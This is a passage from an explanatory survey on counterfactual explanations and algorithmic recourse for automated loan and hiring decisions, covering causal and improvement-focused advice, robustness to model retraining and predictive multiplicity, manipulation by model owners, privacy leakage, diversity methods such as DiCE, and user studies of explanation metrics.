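where t is the approval threshold. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, at least 90 per cent of the people who follow the advice get approved.

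One comparison of the methods used simulated people whose causal equations were known. In one simulation, a model predicted programming skill from causes such as a university degree and from signs such as the number of changes a person had posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Plain counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, which led to acceptance but improved almost nobody's skill. The improvement-focused method recommended a degree or work experience. In a simulation where every feature influenced the outcome, causal recourse produced improvement in only about half of cases, because its recommendations were designed to reach a score just over the threshold of 0.5.

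The drawback is that earning a degree takes much more effort than posting more code, and an applicant who needs work now may prefer the easier option. König and colleagues answer that a company which promises to honour advice to post more code commits itself to hiring unqualified people, and that without such a promise the applicant may follow the advice and still be rejected. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen when a company retrains its model after many applicants have followed the same advice. König and colleagues also accept that gaming a model may be justified if it serves a morally questionable purpose.

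The method requires more causal knowledge than the one by Karimi and colleagues, because the equations must cover the outcome as well as the features. If the designer knows only which variables affect which, the method can still estimate average effects among similar people, provided that no hidden factor influences several variables at once. For some outcomes, such as being a good employee, people may not even agree on what the outcome means.

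### What the adviser does not know

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations are useful to their recipients. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. To "increase income", a person could find another job, ask for a rise or work longer hours, and each has different side effects. The bank applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for five years needs £45,000 to reach 50 points if nothing else changes. If she stays in that job and her pay rises by £2,000 each year, she qualifies in five years with an income of £40,000, because her ten years in the job then count for 10 points.

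Another assumption is that the spread of values in the data shows how hard each change is. On this measure, a year in the job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, but neither figure measures anyone's effort. Effort also differs between people, since a parent without childcare cannot easily take on more shifts. *Follow the Herd* (Madaan and Bedathur, 2026) estimates difficulty from records of how past users' circumstances changed, rather than setting it by hand, and treats common sequences of changes as easy. This improves on guessing from a single snapshot of the population, but the parent without childcare may still be unable to make changes that many other people have made.

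Explanations also leave out how a change would affect the rest of a person's life. A loan applicant who needs the health insurance that a new job offers would be unwise to stay in the old one just to build up years of employment. Conversely, a higher income may be worth pursuing even when it is not the easiest way to get the loan, because it helps with other things too.

The last assumption is that the model is stable, gives only two outcomes, and keeps responding in the same direction as a feature increases or decreases. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would lose that advantage. A lender also decides the interest rate as well as whether to lend. An applicant who learns how to qualify for a high-interest loan may conclude that she cannot get one at a lower rate.

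Leaving features out is also risky, because an applicant may unknowingly change one that affects the decision, such as her years in the job. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features she must not change, or recommending a somewhat larger change as a buffer.

Barocas and colleagues doubt that better data would solve these problems. To give advice that suits an applicant, a lender would have to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting that information would invade her privacy, which is part of her autonomy. The lender also chooses which advice to give, and could steer her towards the interest rate that earns it the most. Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders disclose how they generate explanations and that researchers study what people do with the advice. They also propose that lawmakers consider requiring lenders to act in the applicant's interest, as lawyers must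 for their clients.

### Testing the advice on people

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked participants to play career advisers to students whose internship applications had failed. The students were short of money and risked eviction. Each had a rating of zero to five stars in four skills, and a model that weighted the skills unequally made the decision. Participants read an explanation of the rejection and chose up to four courses for the student, each worth one more star. They earned a bonus if the student's next application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner.

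The model and the explanations ignored the course timetable. In half of the tasks in the first two experiments, the student could complete the recommended courses in two semesters. In the other half, they took three, although a different successful plan took only two. The researchers compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which list the three most important skills in ranked order without target values. Lenders in the United States already give reasons of this kind. A second experiment tested a form of feature attribution that used bars to show each skill's weight. A third tested two counterfactuals side by side. About 100 people took part in each experiment. The table shows the share of applications that succeeded and the average number of semesters those successful applications took.

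| Experiment and explanation | Successful | Semesters when the timetable suited the explanation | Semesters when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1: reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2: feature attribution | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2: reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3: two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3: reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

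A single counterfactual did not lead to significantly more successful applications than reason codes, even though it contained a complete plan that would have worked. When the timetable did not suit the plan, most participants followed the plan anyway and lost a semester. With reason codes, more participants moved on to the next skill on the list if courses in the most important skill started too late. Even so, 74 per cent preferred the counterfactual, mainly because it was specific. One participant who preferred reason codes wrote that the codes felt "more like advice".

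Showing two counterfactuals raised the success rate by 16 percentage points over reason codes, but again led to slower plans when neither suited the timetable. In that case, the better explanation depends on whether a late internship is worse for the student than a higher risk of not getting one. The third experiment also included tasks where one recommended plan took two semesters and the other took three. Participants mostly chose the faster plan and averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 with reason codes.

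The model had not rejected the participants themselves, and the researchers designed the timetables to create the conflict, so the experiments do not measure how often counterfactuals mislead real applicants. A program with access to the timetable could also have recommended the faster plan, just as an action set can rule out a change of age. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that no program can have information about every circumstance that matters to a person. In their experiments, a valid and fairly small change was the wrong advice because one fact was missing.

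## Explanations that fail when models or circumstances change

The nearest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary or in the applicant's own figures can put her back on the wrong side. For example, the applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 needs savings plus half of income to reach 25, so the lender tells her to save 5 more. She does so over the next year, which would bring her score to exactly 25 under the old model. But the lender has since retrained its model on newer loans, and each £1,000 of savings now adds 0.95 points instead of 1. Her score is 15 + 9.5 = 24.5, and the lender refuses her again.

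These failures matter mainly to people who use counterfactual explanations as advice. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) sorts the research on them by cause: the model changes, equally good models disagree, a person follows the advice imprecisely, or a slightly different input leads to a very different explanation.

### After the lender retrains its model

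The usual measure of how well counterfactuals withstand a model change is validity after retraining, the share that still get the favourable decision from the updated model. In *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021) measured it by generating counterfactuals from one model and testing them on another trained on different data. They used German credit records before and after coding errors were corrected, Californian small-business loans from different periods, and records of students from two Portuguese schools. With logistic regression, the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid in 54 per cent of cases for the credit data, 31 per cent for the loans and 29 per cent for the students.

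Switching to another school's students is a bigger change than most routine updates, but counterfactuals can also fail after milder changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, altered neural networks in eight ways, such as resampling the training data or flipping a few labels. On average, none of these changes altered more than 5 per cent of the networks' decisions on ordinary test cases. Yet on the HELOC credit data, 48 per cent of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed. Unlike ordinary cases, which can lie anywhere, these counterfactuals lie close to the decision boundary, where a small change to the model is most likely to alter the decision.

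### Equally accurate models that disagree

Advice can be fragile even if the lender never updates its model. Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models predict about equally well overall but disagree about particular people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Charles Marx, Flavio du Pin Calmon and Berk Ustun, 2019) proposed two measures of it. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender switched to a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction.

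For the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports a finding that switching to a model only 1 per cent less accurate could change over 17 per cent of predictions, and that 44 per cent of predictions depended on the choice of model. Some groups can be affected more than others. In a version of the data about violent crime, competing models disagreed about 72.9 per cent of African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent of white defendants.

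To measure how well counterfactuals transfer between such models, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, calculate

T = (1/n) Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) = g(x′ᵢ)]

where n is the number of people, x′ᵢ is the counterfactual that model f produced for person i, and g is a competing model. The sum counts the cases where both models agree, so 1 − T is the failure rate.

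In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) compared neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training case. Up to 94 per cent of the counterfactuals generated for one network failed on another.

Asking for a larger change helps a counterfactual stay valid when a linear model is updated, because the model has one straight boundary. A neural network's boundary can bend back on itself, so moving away from one part may bring the applicant closer to another. Black and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, the size of a change explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in failure rates. They instead look for counterfactuals where the network is confident and its output changes slowly in every direction.

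Pawelczyk and colleagues found that plausible counterfactuals usually transferred better to other models. One applicant in their data had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four over 90 days late. Ustun and colleagues' method reduced the first number to two but added two payments that were 60 to 89 days late. A method that searched an autoencoder's codes set all the late payments to zero. Most approved customers pay on time, so another accurate model would probably approve that record too. But this counterfactual requires a much larger change, and applicants cannot erase past late payments.

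### Advice that people follow only roughly

Someone whose target is a pay rise of $500 may get $505 or $499.95. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, measure the effect of such differences with the invalidation rate:

Δ = E[h(x′) − h(x′ + ε)]

Here h is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, x′ is the recommended alternative, ε (epsilon) is the random difference between the advice and what the person achieves, and E is the average over possible values of ε. Since h(x′) is 1, Δ is the probability that the person is refused after following the advice imprecisely.

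Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method failed between 43 and 50 per cent of the time when researchers added random errors to every feature, typically about a tenth of the feature's range. Smaller errors would not necessarily lower the failure rate, because for a counterfactual at the boundary of a linear model, about half of all possible errors lead back to refusal, however small they are.

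A safety margin lowers the risk. For a linear model and normally distributed errors,

Δ = 1 − Φ(m / (σ‖w‖))

where m is the number of points by which the target exceeds the threshold, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the error in each feature, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Φ (capital phi) gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. The lender's weights are 0.5 and 1, so ‖w‖ is about 1.12. If the applicant's income and savings each typically miss their targets by £1,000, the target of exactly 25 fails half the time. Aiming to save 6.4 more instead of 5 reduces the risk to 10 per cent, and aiming for 7.6 reduces it to 1 per cent.

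PROBE, a method by Pawelczyk and colleagues, lets each person choose how much risk of the advice failing to accept. With a limit of 35 per cent, its advice for a logistic regression on the Adult data failed 34 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for Wachter and colleagues' method. The average recommended change was larger with PROBE, at 1.56 compared with 0.62.

These errors were computer-generated, and Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments in the studies they surveyed. Real people's errors may be less symmetrical. A cautious saver could deliberately overshoot, while someone on a tight budget may be more likely to fall short.

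### Similar people, different explanations

When two alternatives are almost equally close, a difference of a few pounds can determine which one the search returns. One applicant may be told to save more, while a nearly identical applicant is told to earn more. Gradient search adds further instability because two nearby starting points can lead to different local minima, one of which may be much farther away.

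Researchers measure local instability as the average distance between the counterfactuals of similar people,

E[d(x′₁, x′₂)]

where x′₁ is one person's counterfactual, x′₂ is that of someone similar, and d is the distance between them. Jiang and colleagues report a proof that methods which return a single counterfactual cannot, in general, keep this distance small for all similar people. Returning a varied set makes it easier to ensure that similar people have at least some similar options.

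Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest model owner could exploit the instability of these explanations. They trained models for which people in two groups appeared to need changes of similar size to get a different decision. But when the owner slightly altered the favoured group's data before the search for a counterfactual, the search found much easier changes. In one illustration, altering a man's age by half a year was enough.

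The largest effect was in a model that predicted violent crime in American communities. The average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so an auditor would have seen almost no difference. After the hidden alteration, the distance for the others fell to 1.8. The manipulated model was 80.9 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for an ordinary model. Across two data sets and four search methods, the alteration made the required change between 1.8 and 20 times smaller. These figures show what deliberate manipulation can achieve, not how often ordinary models fail.

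Adding random noise to the starting point of the search reduced the advantage to a factor of 1.2 in one test, but the manipulated model's accuracy was then only 75.3 per cent. Searching over fewer features and using smaller models also helped. The attack relies on a search that stops at a local minimum, so an auditor who can run an exact solver has a stronger defence.

### Planning for the worst change

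Upadhyay and colleagues' method, ROAR, looks for advice that would survive the most damaging change to the model within a chosen range. It solves

x″ = arg min over x″ ∈ A of max over δ ∈ D of [ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)]

x is the applicant's present situation, x″ is the recommended one, and A is the set of alternatives she could bring about. The model f has weights w, and δ (delta) is a list of changes to them from the permitted set D. The penalty ℓ grows as the changed model's output moves away from approval, which counts as 1. The cost c(x, x″) measures her effort, and λ sets its importance. "Arg min" means the x″ that makes the expression smallest.

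The program starts from the applicant's present situation and repeats two steps. First, it finds the change in the model's weights that would most reduce her chances if she followed the current advice. Then it adjusts the advice slightly to lower the sum of the penalty and cost under that changed model. It stops when the sum no longer improves.

Suppose the lender expects retraining to move each weight by at most 0.05. Income and savings are both positive, so the worst case is that both weights fall, to 0.45 and 0.95. If her income stays at 30, approval requires

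0.45 × 30 + 0.95 × savings ≥ 25

and her savings must reach 12.1. She has to save 7.1 more instead of 5. If she changes only her income, she has to earn 15 more instead of 10. Under the retrained model that refused her at 24.5, savings of 12.1 would give her 26.5 points. But if the savings weight had fallen to 0.8, outside the expected range, she would score 24.7 and the lender would still refuse her.

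The table shows results from Upadhyay and colleagues' tests with logistic regression. It lists the share of advice that still worked after the model changed and the average size of the recommended changes, measured as the sum of absolute differences.

| Data | Wachter and colleagues' method | ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected records | 54%, 1.02 | 94%, 3.13 |
| Small-business loans, different period | 31%, 3.57 | 98%, 3.14 |
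| Students, different school | 29%, 8.37 | 67%, 10.88 |

On the German data, ROAR required applicants to change about three times as much as the older search did. It appears to require no extra change on the business loans, but only because the older search did poorly there. Ustun and colleagues' method required an average change of only 1.50, but only 16 per cent of its recommendations remained valid.

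For neural networks, ROAR accounts for changes to a linear approximation of the model near the applicant. If the approximation is poor, the advice may not work even before the model changes. On the German data, only 78 per cent of ROAR's advice was valid for the original network.

### What a guarantee covers

RNCE, a method in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, replaces each weight in a neural network with a range of values and proves that every network within those ranges would approve the alternative. The table compares it with the other two methods on the HELOC data. Survival is averaged over the eight kinds of change and counts only advice that was initially valid. Distance is the average change per feature, divided by the feature's median absolute deviation.

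| Method | Valid for the original network | Survived a change | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 99.9% | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| ROAR | 93.0% | 92.7% | 0.477 |
| RNCE | 100% | 99.2% | 0.948 |

ROAR's advice required much smaller changes from applicants here than on the German data, but only 86 per cent of applicants received advice that worked both before and after an average change to the model. RNCE's advice almost always worked, but it required applicants to make changes about twice as large as ROAR's.

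RNCE's guarantee covered shifts of at most 0.005 in each weight. Most of the networks in the test had changed in other ways, so the guarantee does not explain the 99.2 per cent survival rate. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute the result to how they retrained the networks and warn that another procedure could invalidate many of the counterfactuals. With APΔS, another method that offers a guarantee, 94 per cent of counterfactuals on breast cancer data survived small shifts in the weights, but only 11 per cent survived retraining from a new random start.

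If a guarantee has to cover larger changes to the model, there may be no counterfactual left to recommend. Networks that Kostrzewa and Zięba trained from different random starts had weights that differed by up to 0.6 to 1.0, more than a hundred times RNCE's limit. When they set APΔS to allow for shifts that large, it found no counterfactual for any of the applicants they tried. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) instead offers a probabilistic guarantee, by requiring the model's predictions for the counterfactual to have high confidence and low variance.

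### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also fail because people follow it. For example, a company might advise rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub, but König and colleagues point out that software can generate this activity automatically. Suppose 80 of the original 100 applicants with busy profiles are good programmers, and 100 rejected applicants, only 20 of them good, then use such software. The share of applicants with busy profiles who are good programmers falls from 80 to 50 per cent. If the company requires at least a 60 per cent chance that an applicant is good, its retrained model will reject all 200.

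König and colleagues call a method performatively valid if the retrained model accepts everyone whom the original would have accepted, however many people in the new data followed the advice. They prove that this holds if a company that knows an applicant's new features would learn nothing more about her ability from knowing what advice she followed. Automated activity does not meet this condition, whereas a master's degree is safer because it improves the skill itself. In their experiments, improvement-focused advice remained valid in a wide range of settings, while ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often did not.

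Even genuine improvement may not be enough when places are limited. Suppose a lender can fund 40 of 100 applicants, so it sets its score threshold at 25. If 20 refused applicants then raise their scores to exactly 25, 60 people qualify for 40 loans. The lender has to raise the threshold, and the people with scores of exactly 25 are the first to be refused.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) tested this on four real data sets and two artificial ones. When everyone who could reach the original threshold did so, barely more refused people were later accepted than if nobody had acted. Jabbari's method predicts how the threshold will move, then chooses who should act and what score each should aim for. In one test on Californian income data, raising the limit on each person's change from 0.25 to 1.5 increased acceptance among refused people from 9.6 to 51.4 per cent and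 the average change from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target achieved about the same acceptance rate with an average change of only 0.61.

When the number of loans is fixed, advice to refused applicants cannot increase how many people receive one. If 100 people apply for 40 loans, at most 40 of the 60 refused applicants could succeed by following the advice, and those 40 would displace everyone the lender had originally accepted. Advice can still help an individual, but for the group it mostly changes who gets the loans and how much effort applicants spend.

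### What explanations give away

A lender can't give useful advice without disclosing something about its model. The applicant who hears that she could earn 10 more or save 5 more learns two points on the decision boundary, an income of 40 with savings of 5 and an income of 30 with savings of 10. Only one straight line passes through both points, so they reveal the lender's whole rule, which is that savings plus half of income must be at least 25. For a linear model with 20 features, 20 suitably different boundary points would be enough. More complicated models take more queries to copy, but every counterfactual close to the boundary helps.

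Explanations can also reveal information about other people. Methods such as FACE return real past cases, so a refused applicant might be shown the financial details of someone she could identify. A synthetic counterfactual does not directly copy a record but may still leak information. Models are often more confident about cases from their training data, which can place those cases farther from the decision boundary. Someone who knows a person's details and sees an unusually distant counterfactual for them may therefore be able to guess that the person's record was in the training data. This would disclose something sensitive if, for example, the data covered only patients at a particular clinic.

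If some customers have their records deleted for privacy and the lender retrains its model without those records, the decision boundary may move and invalidate the advice given to others. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, deleting between 1 and 10 per cent of the training cases changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the networks' decisions.

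## Choosing which alternatives to show

The applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 5 is 5 points short of a loan. She could earn 10 more, save 5 more, or earn 4 more and save 3 more. These alternatives are all valid, and an action set might permit them all, but an explanation has room for only a few. Most methods return the nearest. Listing the three nearest instead would hardly help her, because the second and third would be almost the same plan as raising her income to 40, with slightly less income and slightly more savings.

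### A reward for variety

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed searching for a whole set of alternatives at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ ℓ(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

over the alternatives c₁ to cₖ, where k is the number of alternatives the user wants. As before, x is the applicant's actual situation, f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The penalty ℓ grows when an alternative fails to get the desired output. The first term therefore rewards validity and the second closeness, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of closeness and variety.

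The last term measures variety. K is a table with one row and one column for each alternative, and its entries are

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + d(cᵢ, cⱼ))

An entry in the table K is 1 when two alternatives are identical and approaches 0 as they become less similar. The determinant, det(K), turns the table into a single number. For two alternatives, it is 1 − K₁₂², which is 0 for duplicates and close to 1 for very different alternatives.

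Suppose the program is considering the pair (40, 5) and (30, 10), where the first number is income and the second is savings. With the median absolute deviations used earlier, 10 for income and 2 for savings, the two are 10/10 + 5/2 = 3.5 apart. K₁₂ is 1/4.5, or about 0.22, and the determinant is about 0.95. The near-duplicates (40, 5) and (39, 5.5) are only 0.35 apart, so K₁₂ is about 0.74 and the determinant about 0.45. (Mothilal and colleagues average the distance over the features instead of adding it up, which would give 0.87 and 0.28.)

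The near-duplicates are closer to the applicant, at an average distance of 1.08 compared with 1.75 for the varied pair. With the weights Mothilal and colleagues used, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the last two terms come to −0.08 for the varied pair and 0.09 for the near-duplicates, so DiCE selects the varied pair. If λ₁ were 1, the totals would be 0.80 and 0.62, and DiCE would select the near-duplicates. Mothilal and colleagues chose their weights by trying different values and checking how close and varied the results were.

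With three or more alternatives, the determinant also falls when two of them are nearly the same, even if the average distance remains large. Adding (39, 5.5) to the varied pair lowers the determinant from 0.95 to 0.42, although the three alternatives are still 2.3 apart on average.

DiCE also changes the penalty for missing the target. A squared penalty that aims for an approval probability of 1 keeps pulling an alternative further past the threshold, which makes it needlessly demanding. DiCE uses

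ℓ = max(0, 1 − z·s)

where s is the model's raw score before it becomes a probability, and z is 1 if the desired output is approval and −1 if it is refusal. The penalty disappears once the score is past a fixed margin. After the search, the program undoes small changes in numerical features where it can, as Growing Spheres does.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four data sets, requesting up to ten alternatives per person. Nearly all of DiCE's alternatives were valid and distinct. Wachter and colleagues had suggested running an ordinary search from several random starting points, but this worked much less well. With ten alternatives requested on the COMPAS bail data, most of its results were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's alternatives differed from each other up to eleven times as much as those of the other methods, but they were also farther from the original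 case.

Like the explanations for the law students, a varied set of counterfactuals can point to bias. In one set from the COMPAS data, a defendant would have got bail if he had been white, or if the charge had been a misdemeanour instead of a felony.

Developers still use the determinant. For example, *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) adds the penalty 1 − det(K) to its objective and calculates K from straight-line distances. But the determinant only reflects differences that the features record, so DiCE would treat an income of 40 as a duplicate whether it came from a promotion or from a new job in another city.

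### Plans that leave other options open

Reaching an alternative can take months, and an applicant may have to change plans along the way. In *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry*, Sokol, Small and Xuan (2023) therefore compare the paths to the alternatives as well as the alternatives themselves. In their loan example, a person could qualify by taking a full-time job or by going back to university, and starting one rules out the other. They recommend beginning with steps that many successful paths share, so the person can put off the choice.

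Their measure, opportunity potential, is the fraction of the way to alternative a that someone can go while still getting closer to alternative b. For straight paths it is

l(a, b) = (zₐ · z_b) / (zₐ · zₐ), limited to the range from 0 to 1

where zₐ is the list of changes that leads from the present situation to a, and z_b is the list that leads to b. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. For the plan of earning 4 more and saving 3 more, zₐ is (4, 3) and zₐ · zₐ is 16 + 9 = 25. For the plan of saving 5 more, z_b is (0, 5) and zₐ · z_b is 15. The applicant can therefore complete 15/25, or 0.6, of the mixed plan before she starts moving away from the savings plan.

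| Plan she follows | Towards income +10 | Towards savings +5 | Towards income +4, savings +3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | – | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Savings +5 | 0 | – | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Income +4, savings +3 | 1 | 0.6 | – | 0.8 |

By this measure, the mixed plan keeps the most options open. DiCE favours the other two plans as a pair because they have nothing in common, but for the same reason, progress on one brings her no closer to the other.

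However, the zeros in the table exaggerate what she would lose. If she has earned 5 more and then gives up on a further rise, she needs to save only 2.5 more, because the lender's formula counts the extra income. The measure compares a fixed set of counterfactuals and does not account for new ones that become available as she makes changes. It is more informative when steps exclude each other, as with the job and the degree.

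Sokol and colleagues built FACELIFT, a program that uses the same network of real cases as FACE. It finds a person's five or ten nearest counterfactuals and recommends the one with the highest opportunity potential. The table compares FACELIFT's recommendation from the nearest five with the recommendation of whichever competing method found the closest alternatives.

| Data set | Closest competing method: distance, opportunity potential | FACELIFT: distance, opportunity potential |
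|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1.14, 0.32 | 2.40, 0.61 |
| Adult | 2.64, 0.38 | 3.71, 0.82 |
| Credit Default | 0.58, 0.27 | 1.28, 0.73 |

Sokol and colleagues describe the extra distance as a small penalty, but on two of the three data sets it more than doubled. The comparison also favours FACELIFT. When measuring opportunity potential, the researchers required the alternatives to lie at least one unit apart for the competing methods but not for FACELIFT, and alternatives that lie close together naturally share more of their paths. The experiments involved no users, so they do not show whether people would accept the extra distance to keep their options open.

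### Seven measures and 167 raters

Closeness, sparsity and variety are easy to compute, and researchers often use them to decide which explanations are better. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these measures agree with people's opinions. The researchers trained models on three data sets to predict whether a mushroom is edible, which of seven obesity levels a person has, and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals with a method that looks for alternatives near typical cases of the desired class, and selected 85 of them.

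The final sample consisted of 167 people recruited online. Each saw twelve explanations, laid out as tables with the changed features highlighted. For each one, they rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"). Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Because the five ratings were correlated, Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into one quality score.

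They compared the ratings with seven automated measures:

- the number of changed features
- the total size of the change
- the distance to the nearest training cases
- how independent the changed features are of each other
- how strongly a second model agrees with the new prediction
- how much closer the alternative is to real cases of its new class than to those of any other class, known as the trust score
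- how many of the features that mattered most to the prediction it changes

A correlation of 0 means that two quantities have no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated with the quality score to a statistically significant degree. That correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the quality score. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

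The results also differed between the data sets. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number and size of the changes, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the independence of the changed features, the trust score and the share of important features correlated positively (0.37 to 0.52). No correlation was significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. This is correct only if higher numbers mean better ratings, but 1 was the most favourable answer on their scale and they do not report reversing it. The direction of people's preferences is therefore uncertain, but the overall correlations are weak either way.

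Combining the measures did not help. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of predictive model. On average, every kind for which they report a figure did worse than guessing the mean rating. The example they examine most closely is satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three measures and explained 33 per cent of the variation.

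Each data set had only 25 or 30 explanations, which is few for fitting a model with up to seven measures. Within a data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. All the explanations came from one method that already aims for close and typical alternatives, so the raters may have seen few very bad ones. The study is good evidence that none of these measures can replace human ratings, but it does not rule out weaker relationships.

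None of the seven measures captures whether a person could make the change. For *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) wrote 30 scenarios, based on the output of real methods but partly altered to include good and bad examples. 206 people rated each scenario on eight scales: feasibility, overall satisfaction, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. Trust meant believing that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome.

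In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings from the 196 people who passed the quality checks. The seven other ratings together explained about 76 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for feasibility or for trust was each associated with about 0.36 of a point more satisfaction, and an extra point for completeness with 0.17. Fairness added almost nothing. Without feasibility and trust, the remaining five ratings still explained 58 per cent. People's own judgements of an explanation's qualities therefore predicted their satisfaction much better than Liedeker and colleagues' computed measures did. This does not prove that feasibility causes satisfaction, because people may have based all their answers on one overall impression.

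### A person's own weights and limits

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether closeness matches people's preferences. In a pilot, 20 online workers imagined being refused a loan. In each of 20 scenarios, they chose between two ways to get it, one closer by plain distance and the other closer by a distance that weighted each feature by how hard the researchers judged it to change.

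Participants chose the option with the smaller plain distance in 63.81 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers had deliberately selected pairs on which the two distances disagreed, so the figure does not show how often people would choose the closer option in general. Participants' comments suggested that the weights were the problem. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, which contradicted the researchers' ranking.

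Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first session, each person chose between two plans in 25 scenarios, and the researchers used the choices to estimate personal weights. They assumed that the probability of preferring to change feature i over feature j is

P = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

where βᵢ and βⱼ measure the person's willingness to change each feature. If the two values are equal, P is 0.5. If βᵢ is higher by 1, P is about 0.73. The negative of each β, after rescaling so that the values add up to 1, became the feature's weight wᵢ, and the personal distance is

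Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / Rangeᵢ

where Rangeᵢ is the difference between the feature's highest and lowest values.

In the second session, participants saw 15 new pairs of plans. In each pair, one plan was closer by plain distance and the other by the participant's personal distance. Participants chose the plan with the smaller personal distance 80.2 per cent of the time.

The interviewers also looked for the limits of people's preferences. If someone preferred raising her monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 over borrowing less, they raised the income target to $6,000, then $6,500, and so on until she changed her mind. One participant would not aim for a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Another could not imagine a pay rise of more than 20 per cent without changing jobs. Rounding the figures did not change people's choices.

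From these findings, Choudhury and colleagues built a two-stage model. It first discards every plan that changes any feature by more than the person's limit for that feature. It then predicts that she will choose the remaining plan with the smallest personal distance.

Suppose the applicant with an income of 30 could earn at most 6 more without changing jobs. Suppose also that she finds saving harder than earning, so changes in savings have a weight of 0.75 and changes in income a weight of 0.25. Among the five past applicants used earlier, the highest and lowest incomes differ by 40, and the highest and lowest savings differ by 28.

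| Plan | Within her limits? | Personal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income +10 | No | 0.06 |
| Savings +5 | Yes | 0.13 |
| Income +4, savings +3 | Yes | 0.11 |

The plan to earn 10 more has the smallest personal distance, but the first stage removes it. The model predicts she will choose the mixed plan.

Choudhury and colleagues report that the model predicted people's choices with 84.37 per cent accuracy, or 27 correct predictions out of 32. The interviews about limits had produced 369 cases, but in the other 337 at least one plan was unacceptable to the participant, which would have made the second-stage prediction trivial, so the result tests only the second stage. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 68 and 93 per cent. The researchers had also developed the model from the same interviews, and they acknowledge that it may fit these participants better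 than other people.

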